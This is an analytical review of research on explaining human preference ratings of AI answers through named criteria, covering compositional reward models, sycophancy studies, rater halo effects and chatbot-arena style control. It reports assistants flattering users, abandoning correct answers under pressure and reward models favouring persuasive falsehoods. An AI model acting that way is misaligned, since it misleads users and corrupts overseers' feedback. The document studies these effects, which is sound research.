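| Feature | Weight with GPT-3.5 | Weight with Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|
| Considers context | 0.043 | 0.420 |
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 0.244 |
| Factual accuracy | 0.187 | 0.227 |
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 0.037 |
| Readability | 0.184 | −0.120 |

Both versions used the same criteria, prompts and dataset. Only the scoring model changed, so the tenfold increase in the weight on context can't mean that the raters cared more about it. Go and colleagues say the order of the weights is generally consistent apart from a few features. But the rank correlation between the two full lists, calculated from the published weights, is only about 0.27. Detail and factual accuracy keep their ranks, while helpfulness falls from first to ninth and readability from fourth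 to last.

Part of the reason is probably Dawes's flat maximum: when criteria are positively correlated, as most of these 13 are, different weightings can give similar predictions. The two scoring models may also measure different qualities under the same criterion name.

Some of the published GPT-3.5 scores suggest that a criterion's score doesn't always measure the quality it is named for. "Robots" is a correct if unhelpful answer to the Java question, but its score for factual accuracy is below average. Another answer attributes the Mona Lisa to an invented painter of the late 18th century, yet its accuracy score is above average. That answer is several sentences long, and the elaboration may have raised its score. GPT-3.5 gave its highest published score for considering context to a one-sentence definition of a blizzard warning, although the question offered no context to consider. These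 few examples can't settle whether the scores measure truth, but anyone who reads the weight on "factual accuracy" as the value raters place on truth is assuming that they do. To test this assumption, researchers would need people to check the same answers.

The wording of the prompts seems to matter less. When Go and colleagues had GPT-3.5 paraphrase all 13 criteria, the Flan-T5 version's win rate was 0.717, statistically indistinguishable from its 0.742 with the original wording.

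### Leaving out flattery on purpose

Go and colleagues can defend some omissions from the list as deliberate. In a forum post about the paper, Tomasz Korbak, one of its authors, acknowledges that people sometimes prefer sycophantic answers to truthful ones, and authoritative answers to factual ones. A black-box reward model trained on such choices will learn to reward flattery if flattery helps to predict them. A designer who leaves flattery off the list gives it no weight of its own, even if people often preferred flattering answers. The paper lists this control over which properties of the data affect training as an advantage of the method.

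This is the strongest case for a fixed list, but it depends on treating the list as a training standard. The Denver policymakers who chose three properties of a bullet weren't trying to predict anyone's choices, and neither is a designer who excludes flattery from the list. Evidence that raters like flattery would then not count against the list, and might even be the reason for having it.

The designer still has to decide which influences are legitimate. *RewardExplainer* (2026), a method for explaining what a reward model responds to, prompts a language model to look for both genuine improvements, such as better reasoning or coverage, and possible shortcuts, such as unnecessary length, formatting, confidence or validation of the user. A regression on raters' choices could not distinguish the two, because both can predict the choices equally well.

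Go and colleagues didn't apply the principle consistently. They included length because it improved the model's predictions on SHP, and its weight on HH-RLHF was positive in both versions. The raters also set the weights, so a designer who distrusts their taste for flattery still lets them decide how much accuracy counts relative to detail. Flattery can still raise the total if the scoring model mistakes it for helpfulness.

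In his post, Korbak argues that a model with only 13 parameters is very hard to exploit, but those 13 are only the weights fitted to the ratings. The scores come from a language model with billions of parameters, and an answer can win because that model overestimates the answer's accuracy. Naming the criteria does make some kinds of exploitation easier to notice. For example, as n increased, Go and colleagues could see that the selected answers were gaining more in detail than in readability.

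### Replacing the hand-picked list

None of the four main experiments measured how often the compositional model predicts human choices on new pairs. To support the general idea that weighted criteria can predict these choices, Go and colleagues cite two other papers from 2023, by Sharma and colleagues and by Hosking and colleagues. *Dataset Featurization* (Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues, 2025) later reported the missing figures for the hand-picked list, as part of a test of whether a language model could write an equally good one.

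Their method starts with 1,000 preferred answers from each dataset. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compares each answer with five others and proposes five features that set it apart. The researchers group similar proposals, keep one from each group, and discard any that apply to fewer than 5% of the answers. They then build the final list one feature at a time, always adding the one that most helps another language model predict the text of the answers. Raters' choices affect this selection only by determining which answers are in the sample. Finally, the researchers score the answers on each feature from 1 to 10 and fit weights to the ratings much as Go and colleagues did. They also test the 14 original features this way.

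| Features | Accuracy, HH-RLHF | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Accuracy, SHP | Win rate, SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 hand-picked | 68.9% | 81% | 65.9% | 56.2% |
| Top 5 generated | 63.6% | 83% | 61.9% | 65.1% |
| Top 14 generated | 65.5% | 82% | 65.8% | 68.5% |
| Top 50 generated | 68.1% | 80% | 67.9% | 55% |

On HH-RLHF, the hand-picked list predicted choices better than an automatically generated list of the same length and slightly better than 50 generated features, so the researchers' prior was informative about those raters. On SHP, the two lists of 14 performed equally well. The noise ceiling for the HH-RLHF data is estimated at 63–75%, so an accuracy of 68.9% could be close to the best possible result or about six points below it.

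Accuracy did not reliably predict win rate, which Bravansky and colleagues measured using GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. On SHP, the 50-feature model predicted human choices most accurately but had the lowest win rate. The criteria that best predict human choices may not be the best for selecting answers, at least when GPT-4 Turbo is the judge.

Several generated features with large weights have no direct counterpart among the original 13. On HH-RLHF, they include educational content (0.283), clear and distinct sections (0.206) and polite acknowledgement (0.187). On SHP, surprise (0.217) and a playful tone (0.159) were among the strongest. Educational content may stand in for factual accuracy, which was not among the generated features, so its large weight doesn't necessarily mean that Go and colleagues overlooked a criterion. Adding the new features to the original ones would show whether they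 improve the predictions. Automatic generation also produced features too specific to serve as general criteria, such as a lack of detail about the benefits of olive oil.

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, avoided the zero-weight prior by adding named features to a black-box model instead of replacing it. Their reward is

r = w · h + φ · f + interactions between h and f

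where h is a text encoder's numerical summary of the whole conversation, and f contains four measurements: length, toxicity, whether the reply is a refusal, and how similar it is in meaning to the prompt. A criterion missing from f can still influence the reward through h. The price is that the four weights in φ no longer explain the score, since most of it may come from h.

They tested ten language models on HH-RLHF. The best was the reward model that Go and colleagues had used as the gold standard for that dataset. With text alone, it predicted 72% of raters' choices, about three percentage points more than the hand-picked list in Bravansky and colleagues' test, though on a different sample. Adding the four features raised accuracy to 83% and AUC from 0.74 to 0.84. Toxicity was the most useful single addition, with an AUC of 0.80, followed by similarity (0.79), length (0.77) and refusal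 (0.76).

These gains are surprisingly large, because Oprea and Bâra also found that the features barely differ between chosen and rejected answers. Chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. Their refusal indicator flagged about 72–73% of both groups, which suggests that many of the flagged answers weren't refusals. Similarity to the prompt was also almost identical.

They attribute the improvement to interactions, which is possible. Refusing is good when a request is dangerous and bad when it is harmless, so refusals could strongly affect preferences even if they are equally common among preferred and rejected responses. It's harder to see why length should help so much, given that the encoder already reads the text. An accuracy of 83% is also above the 63–75% range for the noise ceiling. The true ceiling for crowdworkers may be higher, but the result needs an independent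 replication before it can count as evidence that black-box models miss these four criteria.

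## A 23-feature model of Anthropic's preference data

Go and colleagues could leave flattery off their list because they were choosing what to train a system on. Testing whether raters reward flattery requires including it among the candidate features. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) did this with the HH-RLHF data.

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, or agreeing with their stated views, at the expense of accuracy. It became widely known in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues had already found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user questioned an answer with "Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The developers had trained all five on human feedback, so the researchers asked whether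 raters were part of the cause.

### How Claude 2 and GPT-4 produced the features

Claude 2 generated a list of properties that might matter to raters. The researchers grouped the ones with similar meanings and kept 24, including truthfulness, relevance, politeness, humour and assertiveness. Two covered whether an answer agrees with the user's preferences, biases and beliefs, one for those the user has stated and the other for those the user has only implied.

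GPT-4 then labelled 15,000 pairs drawn at random from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. For each feature, it read the conversation and both answers, then chose the answer that showed more of that feature or called them similar. The feature's value is +1, −1 or 0. Unlike Go and colleagues' scores from 1 to 10, these comparisons don't require GPT-4 to apply a consistent scale, but they don't record how much the answers differ.

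Like Go and colleagues, the researchers gave each feature a weight, here written α, and used the logistic function to turn the weighted sum into the probability that raters prefer answer A. They could not reliably separate the effects of the two agreement features using the data, so they reported them as one combined effect, leaving 23 features in the published results.

### What the Laplace prior assumes

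Sharma and colleagues fitted the weights by Bayesian logistic regression. Their prior for each weight was a Laplace distribution, the sharply peaked kind that corresponds to an L1 penalty:

p(α) = (1 / 2b) × e^(−|α| / b), with b = 0.01

This distribution is symmetric around zero, so before the ratings are taken into account, every feature, including truthfulness and flattery, is equally likely to help or hurt an answer's chances.

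The small value of b also means that the prior puts most weights close to zero. A weight of 0.01 would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to only 50.25%. The researchers chose this value of b because it gave the best accuracy on a validation set, not because they believed raters were almost indifferent to everything. With 15,000 comparisons, the data can easily outweigh the prior, but the prior still pulls every weight somewhat towards zero. A rough calculation suggests that this reduces the estimated effect by one or two percentage points for a feature on which half the pairs differ.

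As in a compositional preference model, any property missing from the list still has a weight of exactly zero.

### How well the features predicted choices

The model predicted 71.3% of raters' choices in a validation set of 1,000 pairs. Bai and colleagues' black-box reward model, which has 52 billion parameters and was trained on the same data, reached about 72%. With a sample this small, the margin of error on the 71.3% is about three percentage points, so the two results are indistinguishable. The researchers also used those 1,000 pairs to choose b, but tuning a single number should have inflated the accuracy only slightly.

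Like Go and colleagues' model, this one has few weights but relies on a large language model to label the features of each answer. GPT-4 may have let its overall opinion of an answer influence those labels. Sharma and colleagues checked labels by hand and found similar results with Claude 2's labels. This makes an error peculiar to GPT-4 less likely but doesn't rule out a bias that both models share.

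No single feature had a large effect. When two answers differed on only one feature, the favoured answer's chance of being chosen rose from 50% to at most about 56%, a weight of about 0.24. Matching the user's beliefs had the largest estimated effect, followed by being authoritative, empathetic, relevant to the query and truthful. Humour ranked last of the 23 features.

The paper plots 50% and 95% credible intervals around these estimates, the ranges that contain the weight with those probabilities under the model. To test how stable the estimates were, the researchers refitted the model six times, leaving out a different sixth of the data each time. They also hid one feature at a time. Matching the user's beliefs was always among the strongest features, but being authoritative ranked higher in some of these tests.

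Another reason agreement ranks first is that the researchers added the weights of two agreement features, while every other feature has only one weight. They had good reason to report the two features together, but truthfulness might have ranked higher if they had combined it with logical soundness and supporting evidence.

The weight is also hard to interpret because the labelling question asked which answer better matched the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs". If a user asks for a vegetarian recipe, an answer without meat matches the user's preferences but isn't sycophantic. The weight may therefore reflect both a taste for flattery and a reasonable liking for answers that respect what the user wants.

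### Evidence for short lists, and against trusting them

The accuracy is encouraging for anyone hoping to explain preferences with named criteria. A model that adds up the effects of 23 features, each described in plain words, predicted choices about as well as a large network that read the whole text. Its accuracy was also higher than the 68.9% that Bravansky and colleagues reported for Go and colleagues' features, although the two tests used different samples.

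A designer listing the qualities of a good assistant would not include "matches the user's biases". The model could use this feature only because the researchers, who were studying sycophancy, included it among the candidates. If they had left it out, the omission would probably not have been noticeable from the model's accuracy. A weight of 0.24 can change the predicted winner only when the other features give an answer between a 44% and 56% chance of winning. On those pairs, the model with the feature would be right at most 56% of the time, and the model without it at least 44%. If the feature changed the prediction on one pair in ten, omitting it would lower accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points, which is less than the margin of error.

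Hiding one feature at a time shows how the other weights change when a known criterion is left out, but it can't reveal a criterion that neither Claude 2 nor the researchers thought of.

### Raters and convincing falsehoods

A regression can't establish that agreement causes raters to prefer an answer, so Sharma and colleagues also ran a more direct test. They collected 266 common misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun is yellow when viewed from space. Each prompt has a user state one of the misconceptions and ask for a comment. A language model wrote one answer that corrected the user and explained why, and another that argued for the false belief. To make the second answer as convincing as possible, the researchers generated 4,096 versions and kept the one a reward model scored highest.

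They then sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty, based on the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. Five crowdworkers judged each pair, for a total of 1,330 comparisons. The crowdworkers tended to prefer the correct answer, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

The reward model used to train Claude 2 showed a similar pattern. It usually scored the detailed correction above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it did the reverse 45% of the time. When the correct answer was just a brief denial such as "That seems wrong to me", the sycophantic answer scored higher 95% of the time. That last result may reflect the reward model's preference for detail more than its tolerance of flattery, since the denial gives the user no explanation.

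The human test shows that a persuasive falsehood can fool people who have been told not to check facts. Despite the test's connection with sycophancy, it does not show that people enjoy hearing their own views confirmed, because the crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions themselves. The researchers acknowledge that some of the "misconceptions" may be true. One of the hardest, that vegan diets can prevent chronic disease, is at least debatable.

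The effects on training were mixed too. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the assistant became more likely to praise work that the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often as the number of candidates grew. Sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning, so human preference judgements can't be its only source.

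### SEAL's list had no feature for agreement

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to an open-source reward model, trained partly on HH-RLHF, instead of to raters. It used regression to explain the model's scores for both answers in all 160,800 pairs. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the answers on 19 features. Helpfulness and harmlessness were the "target" features, the values the dataset was meant to teach. The others were "spoiler" features that a reward model might pick up by accident. The regression included a separate constant for each prompt, so it compared answers to the same request.

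All else equal, a harmless answer scored 2.09 points higher than a harmful one, on a scale that ran from about −8.5 to 6.2. Helpfulness added 1.08 points, eloquence 0.81 and a more positive tone 0.77. Honesty had a weight of −0.17, even though 96.3% of preferred answers were labelled honest, against 93.5% of rejected ones. This is weak evidence that the reward model penalises honesty, because few answers were dishonest and several features overlapped.

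Harmlessness and helpfulness together leave most choices unexplained. On 73% of pairs, GPT-4 Turbo gave both answers the same labels on both features. A rule based only on these labels would have to guess on those pairs, so it could reach at most about 64% accuracy, even if it were right on all the others. The reward model agreed with raters on 74% of pairs. Part of the problem is that yes-or-no labels can't distinguish a fairly helpful answer from a very helpful one.

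Revel and colleagues also had a language model reword a sample of answers without changing their meaning. The reward model's agreement with raters fell to 71%, and the disagreements were linked to changes in how positive the answers sounded. This is better evidence that tone affects the reward model's scores than a regression weight is, but it doesn't show whether tone affects the raters.

The analysis could not have revealed a preference for agreement, because no feature measured it. The researchers chose the spoiler features by trial and error and by reading examples, and they acknowledge that the method has no systematic way to find them. The labels are also uncertain. In the longer version of the paper, *SEAL* (2024), two smaller models labelled a sample of the same answers. Their harmlessness labels largely matched GPT-4 Turbo's, but their labels for eloquence and tone were in some cases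 completely uncorrelated with its labels.

### When raters reward agreement

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) addressed the main ambiguity in Sharma and colleagues' feature by separating justified from unjustified agreement. The researchers, mostly at Meta, used a language model to assess whether each claim a user made was valid, then to rate each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. They applied this method to HH-RLHF, votes from the website Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a dataset of judgements from people in five countries.

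The table shows, in percentage points, how often the preferred answer was more agreeable minus how often it was less agreeable.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
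| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of cases, less agreeable in 24.9% and equally agreeable in the rest. This supports Sharma and colleagues' finding that agreement predicts choices in that dataset. But the preference was much stronger for valid claims than for invalid moral ones, so much of the effect of their top-ranked feature may come from raters who liked being agreed with when they were right.

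Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. This fits HH-RLHF better than Chatbot Arena, where the largest gap in the table is for invalid moral claims. The three groups of raters also differ, so no single weight for agreement can describe them all. The differences may come from the instructions, the people or the kinds of conversation, and the comparison can't separate these causes.

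The same researchers found that criteria with attractive names can also encourage sycophancy. They trained a small language model using scores from an automated judge whose rubrics emphasised values such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. The model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than models trained with rubrics that played those values down. The researchers had selected values likely to have this effect; randomly chosen values sometimes increased sycophancy and sometimes reduced it.

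### Sycophancy without a preference for it

Even if raters reward flattery, that doesn't show that their choices made the assistants sycophantic. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) criticises the earlier evidence as mostly observational, because such evidence often can't separate the reward model's effect from the training algorithm's.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model can learn sycophantic agreement even without a human preference for it. The study examined OLMo 3, a language model trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. In nearly half the pairs, the preferred answer came from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller model, and nobody compared the two.

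DPO raised the rate at which OLMo 3 abandoned a correct answer under pressure from 12% to 32%, yet the researchers found no example of this behavior in the training data. Only 11 of about 260,000 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and in those the user usually wanted a real omission fixed. Training only on the pairs from the large and small models produced a rate of 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected answers reduced it to 0.6%.

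The large model was far more sycophantic than the small one, and Blank and colleagues argue that it passed this tendency on through faint differences across many ordinary answers. A feature for giving in to pressure would have had nothing to measure in those pairs, so the trained system may still be sycophantic even if sycophancy is left off the list of criteria or is found to have no weight.

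## Overall scores against ten error types

The studies of AI answers described so far used language models to measure the features, so an odd weight could come from the measuring model rather than the raters. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) used people instead. One group of crowdworkers marked which of ten kinds of error each answer contained, and a separate group gave the same answers an overall score. The study shows how much each error lowered the score. It also tests an assumption behind every list of criteria, that people can judge one quality of an answer without being swayed by the others.

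### Two groups of raters and 900 answers

The prompts asked for summaries of news articles, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four models answered them: MPT 30B, Falcon 40B and two sizes of Command. Command is made by Cohere, where Blunsom and Bartolo worked. Including the reference texts from the original datasets, there were 900 answers.

The first group answered yes or no for each error type:

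- harmful or offensive content
- bad grammar or spelling
- exceeding a chatbot's scope, for example by claiming to have opinions
- repetition
- refusing a reasonable request
- ignoring the requested format or length
- irrelevance
- factual error
- misrepresenting the request, which the paper calls inconsistency
- self-contradiction

The second group scored each answer from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Hosking and colleagues took most of the error types from an earlier study in which raters justified their scores, but dropped subjective ones such as ease of understanding. The list covers only minimum requirements, so it can't show how much raters value depth or tone.

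Four people in each group judged each answer. The researchers measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, which is meant to correct for chance agreement and equals 1 when raters always agree. It ranged from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals, which are much easier to spot.

The paper calls these scores good, but AC1 runs high when errors are rare. Two raters who each flagged a random 15% of answers would score about 0.66, mostly because both would leave most answers unflagged. Combining four such raters by majority vote, with ties counted as half an error, would give an error rate of about 6%, which is also the average rate of factual errors in the crowdworkers' marks. The published figures therefore don't establish that raters agreed on which answers contained factual errors.

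### What lowered the overall score

Hosking and colleagues predicted the overall scores from the error marks with a Lasso regression, a linear regression with the L1 penalty, which can set a criterion's weight to zero. Each weight is the number of points an answer is expected to lose if it contains that error. Six of the ten error types had nonzero weights. Refusal had the largest, while factual errors and inconsistency had much smaller ones. When the researchers left out one error type at a time, the other weights barely changed.

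The weight for factual error may understate how much raters care about truth. A refusal usually ruins the whole answer, but the yes-or-no mark for factual error covers everything from one wrong date to a dangerous instruction. Noisy marks also pull a weight towards zero, and the marks for factual errors were the noisiest of the ten.

The raters who gave overall scores were not told to check facts, so the small weight on factual errors could mean that they noticed false claims and forgave them, or that they never noticed them. A reward model trained on their scores would learn little about factual accuracy either way, but better fact-checking would help only if the raters had missed the errors.

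### Why a weight of zero doesn't show indifference to harm

The four error types to which the Lasso gave no weight were the rarest. Hosking and colleagues report that each appeared in under 1% of answers, although the averages from their table are slightly above 1% for two of them. They don't conclude that raters are indifferent to harm, and the zero weights wouldn't justify that conclusion, because the Lasso can give a rare error no weight even if raters care about it.

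Suppose an error occurs in a share p of answers and lowers the score by Δ points. With the usual form of the penalty, and if error types occur independently, the Lasso gives the error a weight only if

Δ × p × (1 − p) > α

where α is the strength of the penalty, here 0.01. The rarer the error, the larger its effect must be to register at all. The table applies this formula to the average rates in the paper.

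| Error type | Share of answers | Smallest effect that could register | Given a weight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.3% | 3.6 points | No |
| Scope | 0.7% | 1.5 points | No |
| Grammar or spelling | 1.1% | 0.9 points | No |
| Self-contradiction | 1.6% | 0.7 points | No |
| Refusal | 1.9% | 0.5 points | Yes, the largest |
| Format | 2.6% | 0.4 points | Yes |
| Repetition | 2.8% | 0.4 points | Yes |
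| Irrelevance | 5.2% | 0.2 points | Yes |
| Inconsistency | 5.7% | 0.2 points | Yes, small |
| Factual error | 6.0% | 0.2 points | Yes, small |

The average answer scored about 3.65 and the lowest possible score was 1, so a harmful answer could score at most about 2.65 points below average. Harm would have needed an effect of 3.6 points to get a nonzero weight, so the regression would probably have set its weight to zero even if every rater had given every harmful answer a 1. Requests for news summaries and product descriptions rarely produce harmful answers, so a study of raters' attitudes to harm would need prompts that produce them more often.

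### The halo effect

For some prompts, the researchers swapped in an answer that the same model had written to a different prompt. These "distractors" were mainly an attention check, and raters scored them below the other answer in the pair more than 97% of the time.

The distractors also test whether people can judge each criterion separately. A description of a lamp is irrelevant to someone who asked about a kettle, but that doesn't make it false or self-contradictory. Raters correctly marked the distractors down for irrelevance and inconsistency, and not for repetition, refusal or format. But they also wrongly marked them as less factual and more self-contradictory.

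Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a quick impression of an answer and let it influence their other judgements, which psychologists call the halo effect. This persisted even though the instructions asked raters to judge each criterion separately and gave a nearly identical example, in which correct but irrelevant information should pass on factuality and contradiction.

Some raters may have innocently misread the description of the lamp as a false description of the kettle, which would explain part of the result. This explanation works less well for self-contradiction, which concerns only the answer itself, unless raters confused it with contradicting the request.

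If the halo effect is real, it undermines the usual interpretation of a fitted regression weight, which assumes that the criterion scores cause the overall judgement. With a halo, the overall judgement comes first and shapes the criterion scores. If raters decided that an answer was bad and then ticked a few errors to match, the criterion scores would predict the overall score very well, even though the criteria had played no part in the decision.

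Hosking and colleagues had one group mark errors and another give overall scores, so no one person's impression could affect both sets of ratings. An impression that both groups share can still affect both sets. If a fluent, confident answer impresses everyone, one group will mark fewer errors in it and the other will score it higher.

The group that marked errors also gave overall scores, and for almost every error type, those scores correlated more strongly with the errors than the other group's scores did. Asking people to look for particular faults apparently made them give those faults more weight in their overall scores. A study that has the same people apply the criteria and give overall scores will therefore tend to overstate how well its list explains ordinary preferences.

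### Errors in confident answers

The researchers then tested tone, one likely source of a good impression, by adding hidden instructions to the prompts. They told the model to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", to sound authoritative and persuasive, to use simple language, or to use complex language. Some prompts had no added instruction. This produced 1,500 new answers. The researchers replaced the reference texts with answers from Llama 2 13B, a Meta model trained with RLHF.

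As before, separate groups marked errors and gave overall scores, while a third group rated how assertive and complex each answer was. The researchers annotated 300 examples themselves for each error type to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out refusals, which rose from 3.5% to 24% under the cautious instruction.

| Hidden instruction | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistency, crowdworkers | Inconsistency, researchers |
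|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Crowdworkers reported fewer errors as the answers became more assertive, while the researchers found more. The crowdworkers reported factual errors at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate in assertive answers, compared with more than half the researchers' rate in cautious ones. Their instructions told them to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. The complexity of the answers had no clear effect on how many factual errors they reported.

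The researchers' own figures are less certain. The percentages imply about 50 to 60 answers per row, so the rise from 12.5% to 24.6% could be chance. Cautious answers were also shorter and contained fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers also knew the hypothesis and could see the tone of each answer. Still, the gap between the two groups in the assertive row is far too large to be sampling error, and the crowdworkers' rate fell when it should have stayed level or risen.

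Assertiveness is therefore a confounder in ratings of factual accuracy, meaning that it affects the ratings but isn't part of what they are supposed to measure. In a regression that used the crowdworkers' marks, the estimated effect of factuality would partly be an effect of tone.

Assertiveness also correlated with overall scores, at 0.68. Hosking and colleagues say the causal direction is unclear. Confidence may impress raters, or raters may perceive good answers as more confident. The second possibility is made more plausible by the form, which asked how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was, since better answers are usually more persuasive.

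The researchers controlled the hidden instructions, so comparing their effects gives some evidence about cause. Assertive instructions raised overall scores slightly, and cautious ones produced the lowest scores. But the cautious instruction changed the content of answers as well as their tone. When asked how to make sloe gin, the larger Command model replied that it didn't know much about it and explained how to make ordinary gin. A rater could have marked that answer down for its content alone. A better test would present the same facts in different tones. The pattern agrees with other evidence, including the high weight that Sharma and colleagues found for being authoritative and a dislike of expressed uncertainty in the HH-RLHF data.

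Hosking and colleagues also report that Llama 2 sounded more assertive than the larger Command model at the same level of quality, and suggest that RLHF may have raised Llama 2's assertiveness more than its quality. They rightly call this preliminary, because the two models differ in much more than their use of RLHF.

### Practice, expertise and fact-checking tools

Hosking and colleagues hoped that trained raters would do better. Practice seems to improve fact-checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had crowdworkers judge the accuracy of single sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model. Individual workers were right 75.1% of the time at first, and 82.7% in a later round, when the pool had more experience. But they judged only accuracy, so the result doesn't show that practice helps people judge several criteria separately.

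Experts don't necessarily cite accuracy most often when they explain their preferences. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,571 preferences on a website where clinicians compare answers to their own medical questions, and 153 of these came with a written reason. About a third of the reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy. This is weak evidence about what clinicians value, because few preferences came with a reason, and even a clinician who cares most about accuracy must choose between two correct answers on other grounds.

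Tools can make factual errors easier to catch. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, planted errors in one of two long factual answers. Non-expert raters preferred the answer without planted errors in about 77% of the cases where they didn't declare a tie. GPT-4o scored 63% with a very simple prompt, and web search raised this to 81%. But with a more elaborate prompt, which had it write its own answer first, GPT-4o reached 78% without search and only 80% with it. Running the code helped much more for judging difficult programs, raising one judge's accuracy from 38%, which is worse than guessing, to 72%. Results on mathematics were mixed.

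Help from an AI system can also sway people's judgments. Jain and colleagues built a fact-checker that was right 87.7% of the time. Sending the cases it was unsure about to human raters raised accuracy to 89.3%, and showing those raters its search results and quotations raised it to 91.3%, though the quotations no longer helped once the raters had more practice. When raters also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict, they did worse than unassisted raters on the sentences it had got wrong. *Show me the evidence* (2026) found no such over-reliance when explanations stuck closely to the evidence, so the effect seems to depend on the form of the help.

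### Whether language-model judges keep criteria apart

A language model used as a judge can show a halo effect. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a language model rated a business model 12 to 13 percentage points higher when a sentence said that a famous investor or entrepreneur backed it than when the sentence named an unknown backer.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared language models with trained human essay raters. It measured halo as the correlation that remained between a rater's scores on different criteria after a statistical model had accounted for essay quality. On one set of essays, halo was 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters and 0.19 for the typical language model. On another, it was 0.53 and 0.59 for the humans and 0.37 for the typical model. The human raters thus showed halo despite their training, and no model showed more than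 the worse of the two. Sunkavalli regards the comparison as unresolved, because an earlier analysis had suggested the opposite and the values depend heavily on how the statistical model is calibrated.

His more useful finding is that the typical halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16 when a model scored each criterion in a separate request, without seeing the others. Go and colleagues had already used separate prompts for their 13 criteria, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also uses them, to reduce the halo.

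*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) measures how much a model's verdict on each criterion depends on whether it checks the criteria together or one at a time. Qwen3-32B, an open model, checked answers to medical questions against up to ten criteria both ways. About 89% of individual verdicts matched, but only 36% of the answers got the same full set of verdicts, because a single change makes a set differ. The model almost always repeated its verdicts when the criteria stayed the same, so the changes weren't random. Separate verdicts are more stable, but the comparison doesn't show that they are more accurate.

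A judge that scores separate criteria may not base its overall verdict on those scores. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, proposed measuring how much of the variation in a judge's overall verdicts its criterion scores explain. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) gives values from 10% for one version of DeepSeek-R1 to 74% for GPT-4o-mini. A low value means that the criteria leave out most of what drives the verdict, however they are weighted. A high value is harder to interpret, because a judge could also get one by reaching its verdict first and then choosing criterion scores to match.

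## Length and formatting in public chatbot votes

Unlike a weight on truthfulness, a weight on length or formatting doesn't depend on someone else's judgement, because a program can count the words and headings in an answer. To study these features, researchers have used votes from Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), a website that began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models, votes, and only then sees the models' names. By 22 November 2026, the site's main text leaderboard drew on about 9.2 million votes on 427 models, according to Arena (2026).

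### Style control

The site ranks models with the Bradley-Terry formula, but gives a score to each model instead of each answer. In August 2024, LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, added four features of the answers themselves. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) calls the method style control. In simplified notation, the formula is

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

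Here β_A and β_B are the models' scores, and each γ is the weight on a style feature. The z values compare the two answers' lengths and their numbers of lists, headers and bold passages in Markdown, a notation that chat websites display as formatting. The regression estimates the β and γ values together, and the site ranks the models by β alone.

Each z starts as A's count minus B's, divided by the sum of the two. A gap of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

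The regression can separate a model's score from its style because each model's style varies from answer to answer. Suppose voters compare models A and B thousands of times, and A wins more often when its answer is unusually long. The regression then gives length a positive weight. If A also writes longer answers than B on average, the regression attributes some of A's wins to length and lowers A's score.

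LMSYS fitted the weights with different sets of features:

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

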